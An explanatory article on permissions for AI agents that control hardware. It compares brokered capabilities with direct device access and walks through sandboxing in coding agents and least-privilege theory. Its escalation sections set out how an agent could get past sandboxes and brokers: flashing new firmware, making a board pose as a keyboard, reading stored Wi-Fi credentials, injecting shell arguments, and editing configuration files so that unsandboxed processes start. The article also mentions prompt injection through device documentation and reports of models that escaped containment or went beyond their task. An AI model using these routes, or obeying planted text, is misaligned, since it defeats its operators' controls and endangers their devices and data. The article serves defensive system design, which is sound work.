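# Tool-use permissions for AI agents that control physical hardware: brokered capabilities and direct device access

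## How an agent's request reaches a physical device

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs the model's tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request, with a name and arguments, that the model writes and another program executes. Most agents have tools for searching the web, editing files or running commands. Developers have also begun to connect agents to hardware, so a tool call can load new firmware (the stored program that controls a device's hardware) onto a circuit board, move a robot arm or start a laboratory instrument.

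Whoever sets up an agent to control hardware has to decide how much access to give it. They can give it direct access to the device through a serial port, a debug probe, or a command line on the host (the computer the device is attached to). Or they can put a separate program, called a broker, in charge of the device and let the agent request only certain operations from it. Both routes lead to the same motor or heater, but they differ in what can block a request along the way.

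The pump board is an invented example. A developer plugs a Wi-Fi microcontroller board (a very small computer with pins for sensors and switches) into a laptop by USB. The laptop also holds the developer's source code and credentials. The board reads a moisture sensor, switches a heater, and runs a pump that delivers 30 ml of water per second into a 600 ml tray, filling it from empty in 20 seconds.

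### From the model to the motor

Suppose the developer asks the agent to water the tray. The model reads the moisture figure and writes a call to a tool named `run_pump`, with `seconds` set to 5, but at this point the call is only text. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), describes tool calling as the step that turns a model's free-form suggestions into calls a machine can execute. The model's training may make it decline some requests, but nobody can rely on that tendency as a barrier.

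The agent program receives the text, and this is the first point at which a fixed rule can apply. The program can check the tool's name against a list, or stop and ask the user. *Agentao* (2026) describes such a program with several permission modes. Its read-only mode denies every tool that could change something, while its workspace-write mode allows controlled file edits, asks the user about broad shell or network actions, and denies destructive commands. Such checks work well on a call like `run_pump`, whose name and argument show what it does, but badly on a shell command that runs a script, because the command may not show that the script opens a serial port.

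The request then reaches the program that implements the tool. Many tools now use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard by which programs offer tools to agents. The agent program contains the client, and the tool's program is the server. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A server for the pump board can therefore reject a duration that isn't a number, and can also reject a duration of 500 if its author set a lower maximum. The error goes back to the model, which can correct the call and try again. The specification only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, so an agent program that never asks for approval can still conform. It also instructs clients not to trust a tool's annotations about its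 own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

The server reaches the board through a serial port provided by the laptop's operating system. On Linux, the port is a file with a name like `/dev/ttyACM0`. When a program opens that file, the operating system checks whether the program's account is allowed to do so, then passes along whatever bytes the program writes. The driver packs the bytes into USB transfers, and the USB hardware adds a checksum so that the receiver can detect a damaged packet. None of these steps checks how long the command would run the water.

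The path is longer over Wi-Fi. Espressif, a maker of Wi-Fi microcontrollers, offers an MCP server for devices on its RainMaker cloud service. According to Shah's *Introducing ESP RainMaker MCP Server*, the server passes each call to a command-line program, which communicates with the cloud service. Encryption on the radio link and the cloud login can establish which account a request comes from, but the server uses the command-line program's login, so the agent's requests arrive under the user's account.

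Firmware is the last software on the path. It recognises the command and sets a pin, and a transistor or relay then lets current through to the pump. The firmware has direct access to information that the laptop gets late or not at all, including the present sensor reading, how long the pump has already run, and the time from a clock that keeps going if the laptop crashes. It can reject a run or cut it short if someone programmed it to. It usually can't identify who made the request, because the command reaches it as a few bytes. After the firmware there is only the circuit. The motor turns whenever it has current, but a float switch wired into its supply could cut the current when the tray is full. Engineers call this kind of mechanism an interlock because it prevents an unsafe state whatever the software commands.

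### Three places to stop an agent

With **direct device access**, the agent's own process can open the device, or the host's interface to it, and send any data. An agent with a shell on the laptop can bypass `run_pump` and the checks behind it by writing to the serial port itself. The operating system could block this, but the shell runs under the developer's account, which has permission to open the port. The only remaining check is the firmware, which the agent could also replace on most boards of this kind.

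A **device-level grant** limits the agent to one device but does not restrict what it can do with that device. The developer might run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and devices, and expose only the board's port. The agent then cannot open anything else on the laptop, including the source code and credentials, but it has as much access to the pump and heater as before.

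A **brokered capability** is a defined operation on a device that the agent may request and a broker checks and performs. Here the agent's process cannot open the port at all. The broker holds it open, receives "run the pump for 5 seconds", and decides whether to carry that out. This stops the agent earliest, and at a layer where the request still has a meaning to check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) builds a broker that sits between agents and their tools and checks every call independently of the model, so that an agent under an attacker's complete control can still use only what it was given. The idea is about fifty years old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it a protected subsystem: procedures and data that other programs can enter only at designated points. (They used "capability" for something narrower, an unforgeable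 ticket that proves its holder may have access to an object.)

Giving an agent a set of named tools does not by itself create a broker. Mahpour (2025), in *Building a Model Context Protocol Server for Arduinos*, gives an agent tools to list the connected boards, compile a program, upload it and send text over the serial line. He built the server because his agent kept failing to run the same commands consistently, and it seems to solve that problem well. He also claims that it removes the risk of a stray command ruining the board. That is harder to accept, because the upload tool takes the program the agent has just written and the serial tool sends whatever text the agent chooses. In effect, this is close to a device-level grant. If the agent also has a terminal under the same account as the server, it has direct access.

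Sharma and Grossman (2026) write in *AC4A* that current systems for software agents give an agent either full access to a programming interface or none, so users end up trusting the agent with more than the task needs.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Security researchers judge arrangements like these by a rule that Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that a small set limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. An agent that waters a tray needs access to the moisture reading and the pump, but not to the heater or the developer's credentials.

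Ordinary computers don't follow the rule. A program gets its authority from the account it runs under, whether or not anyone gave it that authority for the task. This is called ambient authority. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, yet can read all of the user's email without breaking any operating system rule. They argue that this is partly due to how programs refer to things. The Unix copy command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file its user might name. `cat` can do the same job using two files that the shell has already opened for it, and then needs access to nothing else.

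An agent with a shell, like `cp`, can use all the permissions of the account it runs under. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) lists an unconstrained terminal, an open Python prompt and unrestricted network connections among the things that standard implementations frequently grant. On the developer's laptop, a terminal gives the agent access to the source code, the credentials and the serial port, though the developer only wanted it to water a tray.

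A list of permissions can also understate what an agent can do. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In his example, Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice, who writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority to change the file, though he has no permission to write to it directly. Similarly, an agent with permission to send messages to a broker has some authority over the water.

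How much authority is hard to compute. The exact answer, which Miller calls eventual authority (EA), depends on everything that all the programs along the way will do. He proposes larger sets that are safe to use in its place:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The topology-based bound, TA, depends only on which programs can reach which others and assumes the worst about how they all behave. The behaviour-based bound, BA, also accounts for how some of them actually behave. For a pump board behind a broker, TA includes a flooded desk, because the agent can reach the broker and the broker can reach the pump. BA excludes the flood if the broker reliably refuses long runs and keeps count of short ones. The case for a broker therefore depends on its behaviour, since one that fails to do this adds a program to the path without reducing either bound.

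Miller finds it unclear whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. For hardware, it should surely mean least authority, because the physical effect is the same whichever program opened the port.

An intermediary brings a danger of its own, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. By Hardy's account, the company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

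Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it. But the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's account, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass a reference instead of a file name. The reference both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it, so the compiler can write the output without using its own licence.

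Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies, which are programs that can be tricked into misusing their authority. An agent acts with its developer's authority, but its model receives both the developer's instructions and text written by strangers as input. Brokers can be tricked in the same way. If the broker for the pump board ran under the developer's account and let the agent choose a file name for the sensor log, the agent could make the broker overwrite the source code.

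### Where unwanted requests come from

Some unwanted requests are mistakes. The model might call `run_pump` with 300 as a volume in millilitres when the tool expects a duration in seconds. The number has the right type, so it passes any schema that sets no maximum. The pump runs for five minutes and delivers 9 litres.

Others come from prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. A sensor library's documentation could contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to run the pump or hand over the laptop's credentials. An agent that complies is what Hardy called a confused deputy.

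A model can also exceed its scope to finish a task that nobody has tampered with. If the broker refuses a long run, an agent that still has a shell might open the port itself, or load firmware without the limit. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner recounts reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in August 2026. By his account, the reports describe models that escaped containment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

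Karliner runs a security company, so he has an interest in the subject, but his practical advice holds regardless. Before an agent gets access to anything sensitive, he recommends testing what happens when its task is blocked, when a tool fails, and when untrusted text contains instructions to redirect it. He also distinguishes a policy that an agent should follow from a control that prevents it from acting. Such a control doesn't depend on the reason for a request: a broker that refuses 300 seconds of pumping does so whether the request came from a unit error, a planted instruction, or a model going beyond its task.

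### What changes when the effect is physical

Developers can usually undo an agent's code edits because version control keeps the earlier files, but they can't undo some physical effects, such as water spilled into a laptop. Work on agents has only partly addressed this problem. *L3M* (2026), which presents a runtime for agents, cites Steinder and Franke's observation that operating systems for agents still lack an abstraction for irreversible effects.

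Whether a pump command is safe also depends on timing. Running the pump for five seconds adds 150 ml, which is fine for a half-full tray but puts 100 ml over the rim of one that already holds 550 ml. A reading from ten minutes ago may not show how full the tray is now. If the agent starts the pump with one call and plans to stop it with another, the water keeps running while the model produces the second call. A 10-second delay adds 300 ml.

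A device's reply can also get lost. Suppose the tray is empty and the board, now on Wi-Fi, receives a request to pump water for 12 seconds. It pumps 360 ml and sends a confirmation that never arrives. The agent program can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the board, and the usual remedy is to send the request again. Resending is harmless for a sensor reading, and also for the heater, since switching on a heater that is already on changes nothing. But a second pump request brings the total to 720 ml, and 120 ml of that spills onto the desk beside the laptop.

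## What direct device access gives an agent, and why developers grant it

A developer can give an agent direct access to a device in several ways, ranging from sharing a single port to handing over most of the laptop as well. But almost all of them let the agent read whatever the pump board sends, send it any bytes, restart it and replace its firmware.

### From a whole laptop to a single port

Unless the operating system restricts it with a sandbox, an agent's shell has the developer's full access to the laptop's files and the board's port. Access to the port can let the agent restart the board without anyone touching it, because many boards use the serial port's control lines, DTR and RTS, for resets. es617, a developer who publishes hardware tools for agents, notes that DTR resets an Arduino. On an ESP32, one of Espressif's Wi-Fi microcontrollers, a sequence of signals on both lines starts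 the bootloader, the small program that accepts new firmware.

Some developers put the agent in a container and then find that the container can't access the board. In Docker, a widely used container program, the quick fix is the `--privileged` option, which exposes all the host's devices to the container and lifts most of the usual restrictions. An agent with administrator rights in such a container can open the board. On a Linux laptop, it can also open the disk as a raw device, which lets it read or change files that the developer never shared with it. This can give the agent more access than it would have in a shell under the developer's own account.

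Group membership gives narrower access. On Linux, a serial port normally belongs to a group, which Debian and Ubuntu call `dialout`, and any account in the group can open the port. If the developer creates a separate account for the agent and adds it to `dialout`, the agent can read, write, reset and flash the board without seeing the developer's private files. But the group covers every serial port, so if someone plugs a 3D printer into the same laptop, the agent can send commands to that too.

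Docker's `--device` option makes a device-level grant by passing one port into an ordinary container. The agent has full use of the board but can't open the printer. However, the grant depends on the port's name, and Linux assigns names in the order it finds devices. *Reproducible ESP32 Firmware Development with Docker and Docker Sandboxes* (Docker, 2026) warns that `/dev/ttyUSB0` and `/dev/ttyUSB1` can swap, which "will eventually make you flash the wrong board". A rule for udev, the Linux service that names devices, fixes this by tying a name such as `esp32-experimental` to the serial number of the board's USB adapter.

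A debug probe gives an agent access to all of a single chip. The probe is a small adapter that connects USB to a development port built into most microcontrollers. According to es617 (2026), whose server lets agents use one, a probe can read and write memory and registers, halt the processor, step through instructions, load firmware, and erase or reset the chip. It works even when the firmware has crashed. An agent with a probe on the pump board could start the pump by writing to the register that controls the pin, bypassing the firmware's checks.

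Inspecting a board can also be risky. When a probe halts the processor, an output pin normally keeps its last state, so a running pump keeps running while any time limit in the firmware stops counting. If the model spends 25 seconds examining the halted board, the pump delivers 750 ml, 150 ml more than an empty tray holds.

Finally, a program on the laptop can open the serial port and relay it over a network. RFC 2217, a standard for this, covers the control lines as well as the data. An agent on another machine can then read, write, reset and flash the board without access to the laptop's files.

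### Why sandboxes get in the way

Sandboxes spare users from approving every command. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for the coding agent Codex. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. `danger-full-access` removes the restrictions on files and network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask the user.

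The middle mode suits building firmware but not loading it. A compiler reads source files and writes its output into the project, but a flashing tool has to open `/dev/ttyACM0`, which is outside the project and may not exist inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): mount /dev in bwrap sandbox*, a February 2026 change to Codex's Linux code, gives commands a minimal device folder with six standard entries, such as a source of random numbers and the terminal, none of which is a serial port.

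Guides for hardware developers therefore recommend loosening the sandbox. *Codex CLI for Embedded and IoT Development* (Vaughan, 2026) marks flashing and debugging as the steps that require this. Vaughan's companion guide, *Codex CLI for Embedded Systems*, recommends full access for sessions with hardware attached, and suggests that teams wanting tighter control have a person approve each flash command. But its sample settings for the tighter option also turn the sandbox off, so the person's approval is the only check left. That person sees a command such as `idf.py flash`, which looks the same whatever the new firmware does, and is likely to read it less carefully after many approvals.

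Even that check may now be missing. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that on 20 August 2026 OpenAI retired `untrusted`, an approval policy that prompted before every command that changed something, though OpenAI's *Sandbox* still lists it. Its replacement, `on-request`, prompts only when the agent wants to go beyond its sandbox. If it works that way, an agent with no sandbox has no sandbox limits to exceed, so a flash command would run without a prompt.

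For narrower access, OpenAI recommends making specific exceptions with Codex's rules, which allow, forbid or require approval for any command that begins with certain words. A developer could keep the sandbox and let commands beginning with `idf.py flash` run outside it once the user approves them. This is better than full access, but the rule checks only how the command begins. The command runs build scripts from a folder the agent can edit, so the agent can change what runs outside the sandbox.

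Neither Codex nor Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to document a setting for a particular device, let alone for an operation on one. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, with rules for file paths, internet domains and Unix sockets (connections between programs on the same computer). A path rule probably wouldn't give an agent access to a serial port, even though Linux presents the port as a file. Codex's Linux sandbox relies on a program called bubblewrap, and its manual, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, separates the ordinary option for sharing a path from one "allowing device access". The February change used the ordinary option for writable folders.

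Claude Code's settings are similar. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes rules for paths and domains. To get around them, the developer can list commands that always run outside the sandbox, or Claude can retry a blocked command outside it with the user's approval. *GPU + uv in Claude Code sandbox (Linux/NVIDIA)* (wassname, 2026) reports that the Linux sandbox blocks the device files for graphics processors. It probably blocks those for serial ports too, so an agent in the standard setup probably can't read the moisture sensor. By default, the agent can still read most files on the computer, including credentials such as the developer's private keys.

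Some sandboxes outside these two products let users name devices. katosh's *device passthrough* describes an agent sandbox with a configurable list of device files, and Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* covers an experimental way to give a virtual machine an entire graphics processor. Both give the agent the whole of any device the user chooses.

An agent can also reach the board through an MCP server. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, so Anthropic's *sandbox environments* recommends wrapping the whole program to confine both. A server that the developer starts in the normal way can therefore open the serial port while the agent's own shell can't. A broker needs this kind of access that the agent lacks, but whether the server acts as a broker depends on the tools it offers.

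### Servers that open hardware to agents

The best-documented examples are the MCP servers for serial ports, Bluetooth and debug probes that es617 introduces in the series *Let the AI Out*. According to es617, having an agent write its own scripts instead works badly for hardware. Models have seen few examples of some flashing tools and tend to invent options for them. A connection also has to stay open between steps, but it closes when a script ends.

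The serial server can list ports, open one, read from it, write to it and pulse its control lines. In one of es617's examples, a board's start-up message shows that its barometer failed. The agent requests a reading, gets an error, sends `sensor init baro`, and then reads the air pressure. Only one program at a time can normally use a serial port, so the server can mirror the traffic to a virtual port where the developer can watch or type alongside the agent.

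In a test of all three servers, es617 had Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor do the same job on a Nordic development board. Each agent erased the chip, loaded new firmware, opened the serial console and connected over Bluetooth. It then sent messages in both directions to confirm that the two links were working together. The agents approached the job differently but got the same results. The test shows that the servers work with all three agents, but it used only one board and a sample program, so it doesn't show how often agents make mistakes with them.

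These tools are deliberately general. The serial server sends any bytes, and the probe server writes to any address. es617 warns that a bad write can corrupt a device's configuration or leave a chip unrecoverable, and leaves the user to decide which tools to allow. The Bluetooth server has a setting that enables writing. If the user turns on plugins, the agent can also write Python code for any of the servers to run. Users can easily grant broader permissions than they intend. In Claude Code, the entry `mcp__dbgprobe__*` approves every debug-probe tool, including the one that erases the chip.

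ZeroClaw, an agent program with optional hardware support, adds some limits. Its *Hardware subsystem* lists tools that read and set pins, load firmware onto a Raspberry Pi Pico and, with a suitable adapter, exchange data with individual chips. These tools open only the device paths that the user has listed. Loading firmware onto a Pico needs the operator's approval, and no setting removes that requirement. *Hardware subsystem* describes no such rule for setting a pin, although it warns that doing so against another circuit's voltage can damage the hardware. On a Raspberry Pi, users also add their account to the groups that control access to the computer's pins and chip connections. If the agent has a shell under that account, the shell isn't limited to the listed device paths.

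A server for PlatformIO, a popular set of tools for building firmware, goes further. According to Vaughan, it allows some operations, denies others and requires approval for the rest. Its `build_only` profile lets an agent compile but not flash, `flash_requires_approval` makes a person confirm each upload, and `lab_admin` permits everything. These controls limit when the firmware changes, but once someone approves an upload, the new program can run the pump for any length of time.

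### Choosing the device but not the operations

In August 2026, Docker described a setup that protects the laptop much better than a loosened sandbox does. The agent runs in a Docker Sandbox, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, files and network. The project folder syncs into it, but the developer's other files stay outside. A proxy on the host adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them.

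The virtual machine has no USB connection, so the developer starts Espressif's relay program on the host and publishes the board's serial port on network port 4000. The agent builds the firmware inside the virtual machine, flashes the board through that address, reads its output and tries again. Docker calls this "a remarkably good trade", since the agent can reach only the published serial port on the laptop.

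That seems right for the laptop, but the arrangement makes no difference for the pump, because the relay passes on whatever bytes it receives. The agent also runs with permission prompts off by design. Docker advises developers to review the agent's code before merging it, but the board has already run the code by then.

The relay's address needs protecting too. Docker points out that once a serial port is on the network, "anything can reach it", and its example sets no password. Docker also suggests that a second, locked-down agent could watch a production board through port 4001, but the same relay accepts writes, so that agent could also flash the board.

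Web browsers had already adopted a similar division. Web Serial and WebUSB let a page in Chrome and some other browsers use a serial port or a USB device, but the page can request access only after the user clicks on something. The browser then shows a chooser where the user picks a device or cancels. The page must also use an encrypted connection. *In-app browser use can crash Codex*, a bug report on OpenAI's forum, reports that both features were unavailable on a page that used plain HTTP.

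The chooser limits who gets the device more tightly than Docker's relay does, because the browser ties the permission to one website, but it puts no tighter limit on what that site can do with the device. A page with access to a serial port can send any bytes and set the control lines, which is enough to flash an ESP32. WebUSB blocks some classes of device, such as keyboards and storage. But no chooser lets the user share the pump board's moisture reading and withhold its pump, and a browser couldn't enforce that choice because it has no information about how the board interprets the bytes.

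### What a fixed set of operations would miss

Developers grant direct access so that an agent can test its code on the device itself. An agent that writes software can change the code, run it, read the errors and try again without help. es617 observes that hardware breaks this loop, because the program runs on a device the agent can't see. A person has to load each version, press reset and paste the output into a chat. With direct access, the agent can do all of this, so a developer trying out ten versions of a sensor driver avoids ten interruptions.

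Direct access also helps when nobody is familiar with the device yet. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude (Opus 4.1). The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control programs, and finally tried to make it fetch the ball by itself.

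The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early and needed a hint from the organisers.

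In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported three further trials, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
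| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to knock the ball back to the start.

These are small trials, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Neither trial compared direct access with a broker, so they can't show which works better. They do show an agent quickly working out how to use an unfamiliar machine, which a broker's author would need to know before writing any operations. This is a good argument for direct access at the start, but a much weaker one once the agent has found a connection that works, which took minutes for this robot.

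The first trial also had a near-collision that a simple limit could have prevented. Claude's team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, a mistake Anthropic blames on the team's arithmetic. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

Some faults require an operation that the broker's designers didn't think to include. Vaughan describes Codex debugging a board that used Modbus, an industrial communication protocol, and mishandled its device ID. The agent loaded diagnostic versions of the firmware, recorded the messages and found that the board's pending ID had to be distinguished from its active one. It then rewrote that part of the program and tested the fix on the board, by his account without human help. A broker that offered only "read a value" and "write a value" would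 have let the agent see the symptoms but not load the diagnostic firmware.

A developer who wants this kind of help with the pump board can first replace the pump with an LED. The agent can then flash and reset the board as often as it needs, and a mistake leaves a light on instead of flooding the desk.

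## How a narrow permission becomes a wide one

Replacing the pump with an LED protects the desk, but the board is still plugged into the laptop and may still be on the developer's Wi-Fi. The permission "may use this serial port" doesn't refer to either connection, but the agent may be able to use both. Escalation means gaining authority that the grantor of a permission did not intend to give. It can happen without a break-in, because every step can be something a device or program is designed to do.

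### Working out what a grant reaches

A developer can find many of these routes on paper. They list the permissions the agent will hold, add whatever each one makes available, and go through the longer list again until a pass adds nothing new. If A₀ is the original list and Aₙ is the list after n passes, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ {everything that the items in Aₙ make available}

and the work is finished when Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ. This always happens eventually, because the list only grows and there are only so many devices, files and accounts to put on it. Some additions depend on a condition. The agent can get a Wi-Fi password from the board, for example, only if it can read the board's memory and the password is there in readable form. Writing the condition beside each addition shows which change would remove it.

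Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) noted that folklore was full of "secure" systems that someone had compromised within hours. Designers rarely proved their systems secure, partly because simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". The 1976 paper introduced what is now called the take-grant model, and Lipton and Snyder (1977) continued the work in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

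The model draws a system as a graph. Its points are subjects, such as users, which can act, and objects, such as files, which can't. An arrow from one point to another carries rights, including read, write, take and grant. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds over z.
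- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds over z.
- **Create:** x can make a new point and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete rights that it holds.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible set of rules, whether x can ever obtain a particular right over y. But with these four rules, an algorithm can determine this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

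If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in both directions along a take or grant arrow between them, whichever way it points. Bishop calls a connected group of such subjects an island, and any member can obtain any right that another member has. Two agents that can hand each other their tools therefore have one combined set of permissions, even if their individual settings differ.

Miller's distinction between permission and authority adds to the list the effects that an agent causes through other programs. Miller considers current permissions trivial to check but the check unsafe to rely on. He discusses a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of every subject permitted to access an object. If Alice sensibly gives Bob a restricted go-between instead of the object itself, Bob isn't on the officer's list, though he can still affect the object. Likewise, the laptop's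 settings for the pump board's port show which accounts can open it, but not which agents reach it through a relay.

Assuming the worst about every program would rule out even a broker that works properly. A reasonable compromise is to assume that a permission allows each extra action unless the developer can name what prevents it, such as a chip setting or a broker's check.

The algorithm also can't account for a connection missing from the graph, and connections through hardware are easy to miss. In Miller's model, devices are at the edge of the system, where programs meet the outside world. A USB board has two connections at that edge, because it receives the agent's commands and can also send input to the laptop.

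### New firmware through a serial port

For most hobby boards, the first pass adds the most. If the agent can load new firmware, it can make the chip do anything it is physically capable of, and every limit that existed only in the old firmware disappears.

Whether a serial port allows this depends partly on the wiring. Espressif's *Boot Mode Selection* explains that the DTR and RTS signals can start an ESP32's bootloader (its download mode) only if those lines run from the USB-to-serial chip to the ESP32's reset pin and to a pin that selects how it starts. If a board lacks these connections or arranges them differently, someone may have to hold down a button on the board. An agent can't do that if it has no physical means of pressing the button, although the running firmware may accept updates in some other way.

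Even an agent that only reads from a serial port can affect the device. Some operating systems and drivers set both of the port's control lines, DTR and RTS, when a program opens the port, and on some boards this holds the chip in reset. Espressif's own boards have a two-transistor circuit that prevents this. On a board without that circuit, a monitoring agent could stop the program it is supposed to watch just by opening the port.

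An RFC 2217 relay forwards a serial port's reset signals over a network, but according to Espressif's *Remote Serial Ports*, a raw socket doesn't. A developer who wants an agent to read logs could therefore choose a raw socket. The agent could still send any command that the running firmware accepts, but it couldn't restart the board into download mode by itself.

A port that allows writing usually allows reading as well. Espressif's *Advanced Commands* mentions commands to read, write and erase the board's flash memory. An older manual for the same tool, Debian's *ESPTOOL.PY(1)*, also lists commands to read and write arbitrary memory, and to load a program into working memory and run it. A program loaded this way disappears at the next restart, so a developer who later compared the stored firmware with their own copy would find no difference.

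A chip can close these routes if it accepts only firmware signed with the developer's key and blocks attempts to read what it has stored. But the signature check doesn't stop an agent that can get its own firmware signed. The agent can do this if the signing key is on a laptop where it has a shell, or if a build service signs whatever it submits, so the signing key also belongs on the reachability list.

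Encrypting the flash memory doesn't hide passwords and keys from a debug probe that can read working memory, because a running program needs them in readable form. The developer also has to lock the debug port. On some boards that port is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a separate probe. The ESP32-S3, one of Espressif's newer chips, has a built-in debug controller that connects over an ordinary USB cable. A shell on the laptop could reach that controller, but a relay that carries only serial data couldn't.

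### From the board back to the laptop

A USB device reports its own type to the computer, which generally accepts the report. In 2014, the security company SRLabs exploited this in an attack it named BadUSB. According to SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users*, very common USB controller chips, including those in thumb drives, had no protection against reprogramming. A reprogrammed thumb drive could identify itself as a keyboard and type commands as the logged-in user, or identify itself as a network card and redirect the computer's traffic.

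An agent with access to a board's serial port can use the board to control the laptop, the reverse of what the developer intended. The agent reprograms the board to act as a keyboard, which then sends keystrokes to the laptop. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine doesn't block this, because the board's USB cable is connected to the laptop itself.

The route exists only on some boards. Many ESP32 boards have a separate chip that converts USB to serial. The laptop sees that chip, and changing the ESP32's firmware doesn't alter it, so the board remains a serial adapter whatever the agent loads. (The converter's own program has to be fixed for this to hold. Some Arduino boards use a second microcontroller for the job, and its firmware is replaceable too.)

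A board with native USB is different because its main chip connects directly to the laptop. Espressif's *USB Device Stack* explains how to program an ESP32-S3 to act as a keyboard, a mouse, a storage drive or a network adapter. These are normal features of the chip, and it can act as several of these devices at once, so a board could start acting as a keyboard while its serial port kept working as before. On development boards with two USB sockets, the one labelled "USB" leads to the chip, so a developer who uses the other socket may avoid the problem.

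Native USB also weakens the naming rule from the previous section, which identifies a board by its serial number. By default, Espressif's software derives that number from an address stored permanently in the chip, but the firmware can report a different one. The rule still prevents accidental mix-ups between two boards, but it can't stop an experimental board with new firmware from reporting the production board's number. The laptop might then send the experimental board data meant for the production board.

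Signed firmware can still stop the attack by preventing the change, and a keyboard can do little while the screen is locked. According to Espressif's *USB Device Driver*, turning on signed firmware or flash encryption also disables one way of updating an ESP32-S3 through its native USB port. The laptop can filter devices too, but SRLabs warned that generic lists of permitted device types and IDs were easy to bypass. It also pointed out that reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the firmware of an infected device.

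### The board's own radio

A Wi-Fi board that reconnects by itself after a power cut must store its network credentials in non-volatile memory. If an agent can read that memory, it may be able to recover the password. It may not need to, since new firmware can often use the credentials already on the board. While testing, developers also tend to leave the network name and password in the project's source code, where a coding agent would see them anyway.

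Once the board is on the network, it can contact whatever that network allows. At home this could include a printer, a camera and the router's settings page, all of which may give local devices more access than they give devices on the internet. A firewall on the laptop can't block the board's traffic, because that traffic doesn't pass through the laptop. Putting the board on a separate guest network, or testing with a board that has no radio, would remove most of this added access.

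### Arguments and files that other programs act on

An agent can also gain wider permissions through its tools, without altering the firmware. Suppose an MCP server offers a tool that flashes a board and accepts the port name as free text. The server inserts the name into a command line and passes the line to a shell. Shells treat certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so an agent permitted only to flash a board could put those characters in the port name and run any shell command under the server's account.

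This is argument injection, and there are simple defences. The server can accept only names from its own list of connected boards, and it can start the flashing program without a shell. It also needs to check file names, since the agent could give a sensor log a name that points outside the log folder. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends cleaning up file names, document titles and other outside text before using them in a command line. Its advice comes from tests of software agents, but a hardware tool that builds command lines has the same weakness.

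Some tools execute the agent's code even when all their arguments are valid. NVIDIA's testers found that common commands for running tests or installing packages allow arbitrary code execution once an attacker can influence the agent. PlatformIO firmware projects can also include scripts that run during a build, so the `build_only` profile that Vaughan describes, which permits compiling but not flashing, may allow more than compiling. A build could flash the board if the server runs it under an account that can open the serial port and the agent can edit the build scripts.

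The agent may not need to call a tool. NVIDIA found that an agent permitted only to write files can get code to run when another program later opens them. Its examples include a shell's start-up file, Git's settings and the file that lists an agent's MCP servers. MCP servers often run outside the agent's sandbox, so an agent that could add one to the list might get an unsandboxed process the next time its program started.

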